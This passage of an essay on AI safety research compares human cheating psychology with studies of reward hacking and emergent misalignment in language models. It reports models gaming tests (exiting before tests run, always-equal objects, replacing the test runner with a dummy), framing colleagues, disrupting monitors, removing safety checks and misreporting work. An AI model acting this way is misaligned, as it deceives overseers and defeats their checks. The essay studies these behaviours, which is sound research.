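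Losing skill can have the same effect. Khalifa and colleagues measure the hack rate only among solutions that pass the visible tests, so that a model too weak to pass anything doesn't look honest. But this means the rate also rises if honest passes become rarer. If a model passes 96 problems honestly and hacks 4, its rate is 0.04. If it then forgets how to solve half of the 96, the rate rises to almost 0.08 with no extra hacks. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B would have had to lose about 94% of its honest solutions to go from 0.04 to 0.41 this way, so lost skill is unlikely to be the main explanation. It could still contribute by making tasks harder for the model to do honestly, since Roth and colleagues found that most models hack more as a task gets harder.

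Ordinary mistakes can also look like cheating. One LeetCode problem was to calculate the total time covered by a series of possibly overlapping intervals. Qwen3-8B's program mishandled overlaps but passed because none of the visible tests included overlapping intervals. Khalifa and colleagues counted this as an honest error. In its early reinforcement learning runs, EleutherAI identified hacks by automatically comparing a flawed checker with a secure one, but many of the "hacks" it recorded were honest programs with bugs.

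The best protection against these mistakes is to measure ability and inclination separately, as EleutherAI did by testing each model with and without a request to hack. If training had only improved GPT-OSS's skill, its hacking rate should have risen when it was asked to hack and stayed low when it wasn't. Qwen showed that pattern, but GPT-OSS's rate rose in both conditions. Another check is to use tasks where honesty works best. On these, the GPT-3.5 copies trained on hacks did worse on average than those trained on honest answers, which a general gain in skill would not produce.

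## Self-image in people and persona in models

Some models that learned to cheat on code also became more willing to flatter, and it is unclear what changed in them. One possible explanation is that training on bad behavior changes the character a model displays, much as people who cheat may come to see themselves as cheats and act accordingly.

### Inferring character from conduct

The social psychologist Daryl Bem argued in 1967, and at greater length in *Self-Perception Theory* (1972), that people learn about themselves partly by observing what they do. When their inner feelings are weak or ambiguous, they are in much the same position as an outside observer. Someone who is always eating brown bread concludes that they like it. People also consider the circumstances, so they learn little about themselves from an act done under orders or for a lot of money.

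Bem applied the theory to a well-known experiment on lying by Festinger and Carlsmith (1959). Students spent an hour on dull tasks and then, for $1 or $20, told the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Asked later how enjoyable the tasks had really been, on a scale from −5 to 5, the students paid $1 gave an average of 1.35 and those paid $20 gave −0.05. Students who had told no lie gave −0.45. Festinger thought that lying for so little money made the students uncomfortable, and that they relieved the discomfort by changing their opinion. In Bem's explanation, which doesn't require discomfort, the students paid $1 inferred that they had meant what they said because $1, unlike $20, wasn't a good reason to lie.

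If cheating works this way, someone who takes a little money for no pressing reason might decide they are the sort of person who takes money, and then take more. But the students in the experiment concluded that the tasks had been fairly enjoyable, which made their lie almost true, rather than that they were liars. People can draw a conclusion from a dishonest act and still think of themselves as honest.

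Replications have had mixed results. Vaidis and colleagues (2024) had 4,898 people in 39 laboratories write an essay either arguing against their own opinion or on a neutral topic. Both Bem's theory and Festinger's predict that people will change their minds more if they chose to write the opposing essay than if they had to, but the study found no significant difference. People who wrote the opposing essay did end up with different attitudes from those who wrote the neutral one, but they may have been persuaded by their own arguments.

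### Keeping an honest self-image

In *The Dishonesty of Honest People*, Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008) proposed that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest, which they called self-concept maintenance. In their matrix-task experiments, people who could cheat claimed a few more solutions than the control group but far fewer than they could have, and higher pay did not increase cheating.

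This theory implies that people could go on cheating at the same level indefinitely, as long as they keep it small enough to protect their self-image. Bem's theory implies that cheating could escalate, because if people infer their character from their conduct, each small cheat could lower their opinion of themselves and make the next one easier. The advice game in Mulder and van Dijk's study fits the first prediction better, since most of the liars told a lie of the same size twice.

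The best-known evidence for self-concept maintenance did not replicate. Mazar and colleagues reported that people stopped cheating on the matrix task if they first tried to recall the Ten Commandments, supposedly because this made them think about their own standards. Verschuere and colleagues (2018) coordinated a replication whose main analysis covered 19 laboratories and 4,674 participants. Among people who could cheat, those who recalled the commandments claimed 0.11 more solutions than those who recalled books they had read. This difference was in the opposite direction to the original result and was not statistically significant.

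The broader finding that people cheat less than they could is much better supported. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-Telling*, pooled 90 experiments and found that people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. They attributed this to both a dislike of lying and a wish to look honest to others, so limited cheating isn't good evidence that people are protecting their self-image.

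### From insecure code to a bad persona

Something similar could happen in a language model even if it has no self-image. During its initial training, the model learns to imitate many kinds of writer, including kind, careless and malicious ones. Later training makes it behave mostly like a helpful assistant. If a developer then trains it on a bad act, the easiest way for the model to reproduce that act may be to behave more like a character who would commit it. That would make the character's other bad acts more likely too.

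In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, said that AI should enslave humans and gave dangerous medical advice. On eight questions chosen to bring out such behaviour, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, while almost none of the answers from a copy trained on secure code were.

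A simple calculation shows how a narrow act could have such a broad effect. Treat the model as a mixture of characters, and suppose that training increases the weight of each character in proportion to how well it predicts the examples. After *n* examples,

odds of villain to assistant = starting odds × (p_villain / p_assistant)ⁿ,

where each *p* is the probability that the character would produce the example. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the villain starts with 1% of the weight and the assistant with 99%, and that the villain writes insecure code half the time and the assistant one time in twenty. Each example then multiplies the odds by ten, and after three examples they are about ten to one in the villain's favour. Real training is messier than this, but the calculation resembles Bem's theory in that conduct is evidence of character. The difference is that the training process makes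 the adjustment, and the model need not observe itself at all.

The same calculation shows why reward hacking might have a narrower effect. Suppose the mixture also contains a programmer who games tests but is otherwise decent, with 10% of the weight to the villain's 1%. If both would hack equally often, the decent programmer stays ten times as likely as the villain no matter how many hacks there are. What a model learns from a bad act would then depend on which characters it already associates with that act.

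### Persona features

Researchers have looked for these characters inside models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes how a team at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Their autoencoder had 2.1 million features for GPT-4o. They compared each feature's average activity on the test questions before and after training on harmful material, and selected the 1,000 that looked most relevant. They then tested each one by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction *d* to the model's internal activity *h* while it writes:

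h′ = h + αd.

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. The feature that most affected misalignment responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text, so the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. Several other top features were related to sarcasm.

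*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of analysis on four open models. Finetuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice made 17% to 35% of answers misaligned, while harmless advice on the same subjects led to almost none. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a single feature linked to requests for an "evil" assistant made 62% of answers misaligned. Strengthening random features almost never produced misaligned answers, so the effect doesn't come just from disturbing the model.

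These results support the persona explanation, but not the idea that every model contains a single villainous persona. "Persona" may be a convenient name for several overlapping tendencies. Only about a fifth of the features that Vetter and colleagues chose for steering caused misalignment. The three strongest in another Gemma model led to three different kinds of bad answer to the same question, including dreams of world domination and rigid views about gender roles. The features that were best at causing misalignment were not always the best at removing it.

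### Reward hacks have a weaker effect than harmful advice

The OpenAI team also tested two models that had learned to cheat on programming tests. One was a copy of GPT-4o finetuned on 6,000 examples of hacks. The other, from the o3-mini family, had learned to hack about 80% of the time through reinforcement learning with a grader that missed its tampering. As a control, which many studies of transfer lack, the team trained another copy of that model on the same kinds of task with a stricter grader, and it hardly ever hacked.

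Neither hacking model gave any misaligned answers on the team's main test, which asks questions such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. But both became more deceptive in a narrower sense. They more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools they didn't have, and removed safety checks that got in the way of a goal. As training went on, false claims of this kind became more common in the o3-mini model but less common in the copy with the stricter grader.

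These changes are close to the original offence. Pretending to have used a tool and pretending to have solved a programming problem both present a failure as a success. One sign of a broader change was that the toxic persona feature was more active in the hacking GPT-4o than in copies trained on honest code, though less active than in copies trained on harmful advice. It also became more active when only 5% of a training set was harmful, before any misbehaviour appeared in the main test. The feature may therefore give early warning of misconduct, but greater activity isn't itself misconduct.

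### The UK replication

The most cited evidence that reward hacking makes a model broadly bad comes from Anthropic's November 2025 study. Later papers describe it as finding strong and consistent misalignment across its tests. Outsiders could not check that result directly because Anthropic's models and training tasks are private. In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published a replication with open models, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Golechha, Black and Bloom trained two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of GPT-OSS on hard programming problems with three loopholes. A model could stop the program before the tests ran, create an object that counted as equal to any expected answer, or alter the test report.

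The researchers told the models about the loopholes in two ways. In some runs, the prompt described the hacks and asked the model not to use them. In others, the researchers trained the model on about 70,000 artificial articles describing the hacks, a method of planting knowledge called synthetic document finetuning. They also mistakenly ran some models with both.

Most of the models learned to hack, though neither GPT-OSS model did so from the documents alone. The researchers then tested for wider misconduct. In one test, a model working as a trading assistant learns that its firm will expand the AI trading programme if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it can invent a violation. In another, the model can use blackmail to block the introduction of a system that would detect misaligned AI. Two other tests are sets of questions about the model's views and aims. The table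 gives the published results. Those for hints alone are from the runs with the most extreme misalignment, so they aren't typical.

| How the model learned of the hacks | Model | Aggregate score | Framed a colleague | Disrupted the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hints in the prompt | Olmo 7B, two runs | 4.0%, 4.3% | 18%, 18% | 1%, 2% |
| Hints in the prompt | Olmo 32B | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| Hints in the prompt | GPT-OSS 20B | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
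| Documents | Olmo 7B, two runs | 12.8%, 10.0% | 65%, 39% | 4%, 10% |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, two runs | 6.3%, 5.7% | 25%, 15% | 9%, 15% |
| Both | Olmo 7B, two runs | 10.1%, 14.8% | 44%, 71% | 2%, 3% |
| Both | Olmo 32B | 5.6% | 16% | 3% |
| Both | GPT-OSS 20B | 2.3% | 0% | 14% |

The aggregate scores are lower than the true averages of the four tests. Each score is the sum of the four test rates divided by six, apparently because two tests that the researchers dropped as unsuitable still count as zeros. Dividing by four instead would make the scores 1.5 times as large, ranging from about 3% to 22%.

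The more important comparison is with copies that went through the same training with the loopholes closed. Among the models trained with hints, most of those that hacked did worse than their copies on the framing and monitoring tests, but GPT-OSS-120b differed little from its copy. Among the models prepared with documents, Olmo 32B had a significantly higher aggregate misalignment score than its copy. One run of Olmo 7B had the highest score in this group, but the evidence for that model was weaker because its copy had also become somewhat more misaligned. With both hints and documents, three models scored significantly higher than their copies, and GPT-OSS-120b scored significantly lower.

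Even these comparisons aren't perfectly matched, because the copies in the runs with hints trained under a small penalty for drifting from the original model, while most of the hacking runs in the table had no such penalty. The penalty itself seemed to matter in one pair of runs. The model trained with it hacked just as often, but its written reasoning more often falsely described the model as solving the problem.

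Golechha and colleagues conclude that the models hacked consistently but did not consistently show wider misalignment. Misconduct rose mostly where it helped to achieve something, such as a larger AI trading programme. On the standard questions about a model's wishes and opinions, where a malicious answer gains nothing, the rates in the table's runs were between 0% and 4.4%. This looks more like a readiness to cheat for a goal than a generally bad character. But these questions may not be sensitive enough to detect a bad character, because the rates barely changed even when the researchers trained Olmo 32B on the insecure code that first made emergent misalignment famous. That training raised the aggregate score by about four percentage points, so for this model the effect of reward hacking may not be much milder than that of insecure code.

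### Hacking without wider misconduct

Yudelson and Ivanov found even less. They trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, without hints or documents, so both models had to discover the hacks themselves. The training tasks were also more varied, and the researchers designed one large group of them so that no single exploit would always work. GPT-OSS got around this by replacing the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. It often wrote "let's cheat" before hacking, while Kimi never announced its hacks.

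The hacking carried over unevenly to new tasks. Both models cheated more against a chess engine. In a task where the expected hack was to obtain more processors than the rules allowed, the trained model mainly found a different hack, doing long calculations before the timer started. In a maze task, the file that calculated the reward was accessible, but the model rarely looked for it. When it did, it exploited the file.

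There was almost no wider misconduct. On the questions from Betley and colleagues, misaligned answers stayed at around 1%. Scores were close to zero on six tests that covered sabotage, cooperation with malicious users and similar behaviour, except that Kimi sometimes failed the monitoring test, as it had before the training.

Yudelson and Ivanov infer that the models had learned a set of tricks and a mild tendency to use them, but no general disposition. They argue that a model with a general drive for reward would have improved fairly evenly wherever there was a score to game. This argument is not decisive, because their training slightly penalised long answers, which could have discouraged the models from exploring even if they had such a drive. The evidence against a bad persona is stronger, because answering a question cruelly or agreeing to help a criminal takes no exploration, and the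 models had many chances to do both.

### Possible reasons for the difference

Both of Yudelson and Ivanov's models became misaligned when finetuned on insecure code, so they were not immune to emergent misalignment. This suggests that imitation might spread bad character where reinforcement doesn't. Examples written by another model contain much more information than a score, including a tone and style that may belong to a particular character. In Vetter and colleagues' experiments, human-written web pages about villains did not reliably cause misalignment, but question-and-answer pairs that a model wrote from the same material did.

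Yet the training method can't be the main explanation. When the OpenAI team used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini for bad advice, it became broadly misaligned, and some of its reasoning mentioned a "bad boy persona". When the team finetuned GPT-4o to imitate reward hacks, it gave no malicious answers on the main test. In these experiments, the behavior the models learned mattered more than the training method. Harmful advice made models malicious whether they learned it by imitation or by reward, while test hacking made them deceptive in narrower ways. This fits the calculation with the decent programmer, since many people who cut corners on tests would never tell someone to take a dangerous dose of medicine. The August 2025 study "School of Reward Hacks" complicates this conclusion, because later papers report that imitating mostly harmless hacks did make some models broadly misaligned.

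**Documents about hacking** might matter because they give the model a concept of reward hacking, perhaps with bad associations, before it starts to hack. A model that finds a useful command by chance might not connect it with anything. In the UK replication, Olmo 7B was much more misaligned after reading documents than after receiving hints, but Olmo 32B was not. The documents alone raised the misalignment scores of two of the four models before any reinforcement learning. However, documents aren't necessary, since some models that received only hints also became more misaligned. So did Llama-3.3-70B in a replication reported in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), where earlier training on documents that approved of hacking made the result worse. Hints in a prompt could work the same way as documents, since both describe the hack before the model tries it.

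Researchers disagree about whether training a model on a greater variety of hacks makes it more likely to develop a persona. Golechha and colleagues suspect that a model can memorise three hacks without changing much else, and that a large variety would force it to learn something more general and closer to a persona. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that a few hacks might give a model a single identity as a reward hacker, while many different ones would only teach it more techniques. Their results fit this second idea, but they also used different models from Golechha and colleagues and left out the hints and documents. Testing the effect of variety would require training two copies of one model on the same number of rewarded hacks, one with three types of hack and the other with thirty.

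The last proposal is that emergent misalignment depends on the **consistency of the starting persona**. Golechha and colleagues think it may involve a step from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". Many open models have a weakly defined persona, and some have trouble giving their own name, so they may not take this step. If so, training a model to have a firm character before reinforcement learning should make the misalignment worse. Finetuning on insecure code misaligned Kimi and GPT-OSS, which counts against this as a complete explanation, but the starting persona could matter more in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts.

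This proposal also shows how loose the parallel with people is. In Bem's theory, people rely most on their conduct to judge what they are like when they have little other evidence, so a clear sense of self should protect them. Under the proposal for models, a strong and consistent character should instead let the damage spread further.

Published results may also make broad misalignment from rewarding hacks look more common than it is. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post reports that several private attempts to produce it failed and went unpublished.

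### A hacking direction that also affects lying

A steering experiment published in October 2026 links reward hacking to dishonesty in a model that the researchers had not trained to hack. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, studied Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B on programming problems with faulty tests that an honest solution can't pass. Without intervention, the model hacked 27% of these problems.

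They compared its internal activity in passages where it was hacking with passages where it explicitly decided not to. For each kind of passage, they calculated the average difference from the rest of the same transcript, which gave one vector for hacking, v_h, and one for declining, v_d. After scaling both to length 1, they defined the hacking direction as

u = (v_h − v_d) / ‖v_h − v_d‖.

The subtraction removes what the two kinds of passage share, such as a tendency to come just before the model acts. The model associates this direction with words such as "trick" and "disguise".

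Meek and colleagues then had the model write short stories in which someone asks the main character a question, and an honest answer would have bad consequences for the character. They used six prompts and collected 20 stories per prompt at each steering strength. When they steered the model along the hacking direction, its characters lied more and told the truth less. Steering the opposite way made the characters more honest, but the effect was smaller. These opposite effects suggest that the steering did more than generally disrupt the model's writing.

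This shows that the model's representation of hacking on code overlaps with its representation of lying in a situation unrelated to code. Training that strengthened this direction could therefore increase both. But the experiment did not train the model to hack, so it does not show that rewarding hacking strengthens the direction. The liars were also fictional, and a model may write more lies for its characters without telling more to its users, just as a novelist can write a convincing liar without becoming less honest.

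### Telling a persona from a set of tricks

One way to distinguish the two is to remove the benefit of misconduct. In the trading test, researchers could change the emails so that the firm expands the AI programme whatever happens to the human managers. If a hacking model still framed someone more often than a copy trained with the loopholes closed, that would be evidence of a changed character.

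A model can also have a changed persona that appears only in certain settings. In *Conditional misalignment*, researchers trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations. The model answered ordinary test questions almost perfectly, but when the prompt asked for answers in a code template, 22% of its answers were misaligned, including answers to questions unrelated to programming. These answers were malicious in ways that the training examples weren't, so the model had learned more than a set of coding tricks. Yudelson and Ivanov do not report asking their character questions in the format of their coding tasks, so their models could have a bad persona that appears only in that format.

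Researchers could also compare the internal activity of two copies of a model, one trained with the loopholes open and one with them closed. They would measure the toxic persona feature and the hacking direction while both copies do something unrelated, such as giving advice about a family dispute. Greater activity in the hacking copy would suggest a broad change. Researchers could then weaken the persona feature. Hacking and wider misconduct should both decline if a persona is behind them, but the hacking should continue if the model has only learned tricks.

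Unlearning offers a further test, in which researchers penalise a model for the three hacks it has learned until it stops using them. If it had learned only those hacks, it should now behave like a model that never hacked. If it still lies about its work or falsely accuses colleagues, the training must have changed something besides its knowledge of the hacks.

The corresponding experiment on people would randomly give some of them an easy opportunity to cheat, ask everyone how honest they consider themselves, and then offer everyone an unrelated temptation. If cheating spreads through self-image, those who had the opportunity should rate themselves as less honest and give in to the temptation more often, and this second effect should shrink when something restores their opinion of themselves. However, asking people how honest they are may change their self-image, by reminding them of their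 standards or prompting them to defend what they did.

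## Justifying the act: moral disengagement and inoculation prompting

People can cheat and still think of themselves as honest if they find an excuse. Psychologists have long suspected that such excuses help small offences grow into larger ones. Experiments on language models seem to show the opposite effect, since telling a model during training that it is allowed to hack can keep the hacking from spreading into wider misconduct.

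### Eight ways to excuse cheating

Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement says that people mostly keep to their moral standards because they expect to condemn themselves if they don't. But they can switch off this self-condemnation for a particular act without giving up the standard, so someone can be honest with friends and still defraud an employer. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999), Bandura described eight ways people do this. The table applies them to a student who copies answers in an exam.

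| Mechanism | What the student might think |
|---|---|
| Moral justification | "My family depends on my scholarship, so I owe it to them to pass." |
| Euphemistic labelling | "I was only checking my answers against hers." |
| Advantageous comparison | "Other people pay someone to sit the whole exam." |
| Displacement of responsibility | "My tutor told me to do whatever it takes." |
| Diffusion of responsibility | "The whole row was sharing answers." |
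| Disregard or distortion of consequences | "Nobody gets a lower mark because of me." |
| Dehumanisation | "The examiners are just robots with red pens." |
| Attribution of blame | "They asked for it by setting such an unfair paper." |

Bandura, who was writing mainly about violence, thought people disengage gradually. They begin with acts they can tolerate with some discomfort, and as their self-reproach weakens, they become able to do worse things.

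An excuse made before an act can help cause it by reducing the guilt a person expects to feel. An excuse made afterwards may make the next act easier. Which other acts an excuse covers depends on its content. Mulder and van Dijk give the example of an employee who has claimed too much in expenses. The excuse that everyone is dishonest now and then would also cover cheating in an exam, but the excuse that the sum is tiny compared with the company's revenue would not.

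### Experiments on excuses

Welsh and colleagues found more cheating when temptation grew in steps, and they also measured how much participants excused their own behavior. But people inclined to cheat may simply be inclined to make excuses too. Mulder and van Dijk therefore randomly assigned participants to write either excuses or objections. They also measured moral identity, meaning how central being moral is to a person's sense of self. They expected excuses to have less effect on people with a strong moral identity, who would find them less convincing.

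In their first study, 373 people imagined splitting a €40 restaurant bill on a business trip and then claiming either their own €10 or the full €40 from their employer. Half wrote an argument that claiming the full amount was fine, and half that it wasn't. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how inclined they would be to overclaim on a second trip. Those who had defended the full claim were about 1.1 points more inclined, and the difference was about the same whether their imagined first claim was honest or not. In the regression table, people who had imagined an honest first claim were also about half a point more inclined to overclaim later, the opposite of escalation.

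After a dishonest first claim, excuses made a difference of about 1.5 points among people with a weak moral identity and 0.8 among those with a strong one. After an honest claim, the pattern reversed. The overall test of this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

In the second study, which gave clearer results, 150 psychology students imagined a cashier handing them €5 too much, and either kept the money or gave it back. After writing their arguments, they imagined a greengrocer giving them €10 too much. Excuses raised the inclination to keep the €10 by about one point on a four-point scale among students with a weak moral identity who had kept the first €5, but had almost no effect on students with a strong moral identity.

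The third study used the advice game, so the lies were real. Writing excuses had no overall effect on whether liars told a bigger or smaller lie in the second round. Among students with a weak moral identity, those who wrote excuses tended towards bigger lies, but again the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

All three studies compared people who wrote excuses with people who wrote objections, and none included a group that wrote neither. Some of the difference may therefore come from objections making people more honest. Participants also wrote excuses because they were asked to, whether or not they believed them. These experiments give some support to the idea that excuses make a repeat offence easier for people who care less about being moral, but little support to the idea that excuses drive escalation in general.

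### How inoculation prompting works

Two teams introduced inoculation prompting in October 2025. It is meant for training data that teaches a model something useful along with something unwanted, such as programming skill along with reward hacks. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used the following steps:

1. Collect coding problems with example answers that contain hacks.
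2. Add an instruction to each problem that asks for the hack, such as a request for code that works only on the test case shown.
3. Finetune the model on the altered problems, leaving the answers as they are.
4. Remove the instruction and use the model with ordinary prompts.

In reinforcement learning, the instruction is present while the model makes its own attempts.

Wichers and colleagues finetuned the small model Qwen-2-7B on answers that were all hacks. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model then solved more problems correctly than it had before training. It had apparently learned from these answers to write working code and follow instructions, without learning to hack by default. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to use a particular programming language, were much less effective.

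Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, showed how selective the method can be. They finetuned GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the added instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When tested without the instruction, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. They also tried the method when training on insecure code, which normally causes emergent misalignment. With the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in every training example, the model still learned to write insecure code, but it rarely gave malicious answers to other questions.

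Tan and colleagues think the method works by making the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so that training changes the model less. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses a similar idea as a formula. For a problem *x* and an answer *y*, it defines how much the instruction explains the answer as

A(x, y) = log π(y | x, with instruction) − log π(y | x, without instruction).

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model would write a certain hack 1% of the time without the instruction and 50% of the time with it. A is then log 50, or about 3.9. To make the hack certain, training without the instruction would have to raise its log-probability by log 100, or about 4.6. Training with the instruction would have to raise it by only log 2, or about 0.7. The difference is A, the increase that the instruction already supplies, so training doesn't have to build it into the weights.

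The same reasoning applies to the earlier calculation with the villain and the assistant. If an instruction makes the assistant write insecure code as often as the villain does, the examples are no longer evidence for one character over the other.

If this explanation is right, instructions that bring out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training should also inoculate better. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between these two effects in four experiments. But several instructions inoculated Qwen-2-7B even though none of them made it hack before training. Wording can also matter in ways that are hard to predict. When Wichers and colleagues trained a model on data that encouraged flattery, telling it to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was.

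The method also has practical limits. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that many instructions failed to bring out harmful behaviour, probably because the model refused to follow them. Alex Mallen, one of Wichers's co-authors, notes that broad instructions seem to work in reinforcement learning, while supervised finetuning needs a description of the particular misbehaviour. This is probably because in reinforcement learning the model writes its attempts under the instruction, so the instruction already makes them probable. In supervised finetuning, a broad instruction may not make hacks that came from another source much more probable.

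### Permission in the prompt and permission learned beforehand

According to later papers, Anthropic's November 2025 study found that giving a model permission to hack during reinforcement learning greatly reduced wider misalignment, while condemning hacking more strongly increased it. In *Shallow Beliefs*, published in September 2026, Jose and Stastny tested permission on Llama-3.3-70B. They also asked whether a developer could give permission in advance to protect a model from later training outside the developer's control.

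The researchers used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. The prompt described two hacks: ending the program before the tests ran, and hardcoding the expected answers. In some runs, they also gave the model permission to hack. In one version, they told the model that its only goal was to make the grading script pass. In the other, they asked it to hack whenever it could because this would help the developers find flaws, and they described hacking as helpful and aligned in this case.

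Jose and Stastny measured misalignment as the average of ten scores. Eight came from simulated conversations in which another AI model tried to draw out misconduct, and two came from tests of whether the model would frame a colleague or disrupt a monitor. Models that learned to hack without permission scored 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs. Those that learned to hack with permission scored about the same as models that never learned to hack.

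The instruction therefore worked, but it had little wider misalignment to prevent. With the monitoring test left out, hacking without permission raised the average score only from 0.265 to 0.298.

To give Llama permission in advance, the researchers finetuned it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in training. One was a fictional magazine article from 2035 about how AI safety researchers "learned to love the hack". The finetuned model's responses favored hacking, defended that view in debates, and were more approving of its own hacks than the original Llama's were. Yet after it learned to hack through reinforcement learning, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, and even its best run was worse than the worst run of the ordinary hackers.

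Part of this gap existed before the model learned to hack. The documents alone raised its rate of disrupting the monitor from almost zero to about 90%, which adds roughly 0.09 to an average of ten scores. Excluding that test, hacking raised the document-trained model's average score from 0.298 to 0.432, while the same training with the loopholes closed raised it only to 0.334. So the documents seem to have caused some misalignment themselves and also made the effects of hacking worse.

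Jose and Stastny suggest that synthetic documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an old one. In another experiment, they trained Llama on documents that linked hacking with judging acts by their consequences. After learning to hack, this model gave more such reasons for its moral choices. By contrast, the documents in favour of hacking had to overcome an association between hacking and misconduct that Llama presumably learned from ordinary text, and may have strengthened it by discussing hacking so much. This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm with one model and one set of coding problems. A larger or more specific set of documents might have worked.

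### Mixed results with permission and prohibition

The UK AI Security Institute's replication also tested the effect of permitting hacking. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B six times, each with a different prompt ending. Some endings asked for or allowed hacking, others forbade it or called it misaligned, and the rest were neutral or absent. The model learned to hack every time, and fastest when the prompt encouraged it. The highest rates of framing a colleague and disrupting the monitor appeared in runs with permission to hack, the opposite of what inoculation should achieve.

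Jose and Stastny describe this as no measurable benefit, while Golechha and colleagues say only that their results are less clear than Anthropic's. The experiment is weak evidence either way because it had only one run per ending, used a small model, and penalized drift from the original model during training, which may itself have reduced misalignment.

Reverse inoculation means telling a model during training that hacking is wrong while still rewarding it for hacking. If permission limits the spread of misconduct by making the hack acceptable, condemnation should increase the spread, because the model practises disobeying an instruction it associates with being good. The researchers who had trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 by reinforcement learning alone tried this with strongly worded prompts, one of which called hacking profoundly unsafe and completely unacceptable. Hacking fell briefly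 and then recovered, and their tests for wider misconduct showed almost no change.

This doesn't rule out an effect, because the researchers added the prohibition after the model had learned to hack. The model never mentioned the prohibition in the transcripts they read, so it may have been ignoring it. But Jose had a similar result with a different training method, supervised finetuning. In *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, a post from earlier in 2026, he reports that describing bad acts as worse did not increase their spread.

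### Misalignment that returns with the right prompt

An inoculated model may behave well only because its ordinary prompts don't resemble its training. *Conditional misalignment* tested this by finetuning GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The model seemed well behaved without a system prompt, but it gave misaligned answers when an apparently harmless system prompt described it as a truth-seeking AI. The same prompt did not cause misalignment in the original GPT-4.1 or in copies trained on secure code.

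One dataset had 90 harmless-looking questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. After ordinary finetuning on it, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler in 31% of answers to questions in the same format. Adding "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training usually brought this rate close to zero, but it rose to almost 100% when the researchers put the instruction back in the prompt. The rate was also high for some copies of the model when the prompt said "Never adopt any unexpected characters." The model seems to have linked the behaviour to the instruction's wording or form, not just its meaning.

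*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) examined this link inside two sizes of Qwen2.5. Prompts were best at bringing back an inoculated behaviour when they put the model in an internal state close to its state during training. This similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity of wording did, although the evidence is only correlational.

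A legitimate reason for the request does not entirely solve the problem. Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code did not cause broad misalignment if users asked for the code for teaching purposes. But when the later researchers asked GPT-4.1 unrelated questions in a similar teaching context, about 7% of its answers were misaligned.

These experiments used supervised finetuning, and the problem may be smaller in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts. To imitate this, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers, written either by GPT-4.1 itself or by another model. When they repeated the training instruction in the test, the model trained on its own answers gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% for the one trained on the other model's answers. With similar or opposite instructions, the model trained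 on its own answers gave none. The researchers did not test full reinforcement learning.

### Why excuses and permission seem to have opposite effects

One reply to the apparent contradiction is that an excuse differs from permission. A student who makes excuses for copying still knows that the rules forbid it, whereas a student who looks up answers in an open-book exam breaks no rule. Likewise, a model that hacks because its developer asked it to is not gaming the task, so it has no violation to generalise from.

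The distinction makes sense for people, although it isn't always sharp. Bandura counts "my boss told me to" as an excuse, but it can also describe a real instruction. Whether the instruction removes the violation depends on whether the boss had the right to allow the act and whether the person still thinks it is wrong.

But the reply doesn't explain the model results very well. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" prevents misalignment from spreading, yet it doesn't permit anything and makes the behaviour sound worse. Tan and colleagues also taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, then used "You are Bob" as the inoculation prompt. This reduced the spread of Spanish about as well as a direct instruction to speak it, even though the prompt didn't mention what was allowed.

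Inoculation can work without an instruction that permits the behaviour. *Inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting* describes a method in which researchers attach a small set of extra weights that already carry the unwanted trait, train the model, then remove the extra weights. This suppressed the trait more strongly than prompts did. Riché and Warncke (2026) found in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that even a fixed, arbitrary prompt can keep a learned trait from appearing once the prompt is removed. Part of the benefit of inoculation prompting may therefore come from tying the behaviour to a cue.

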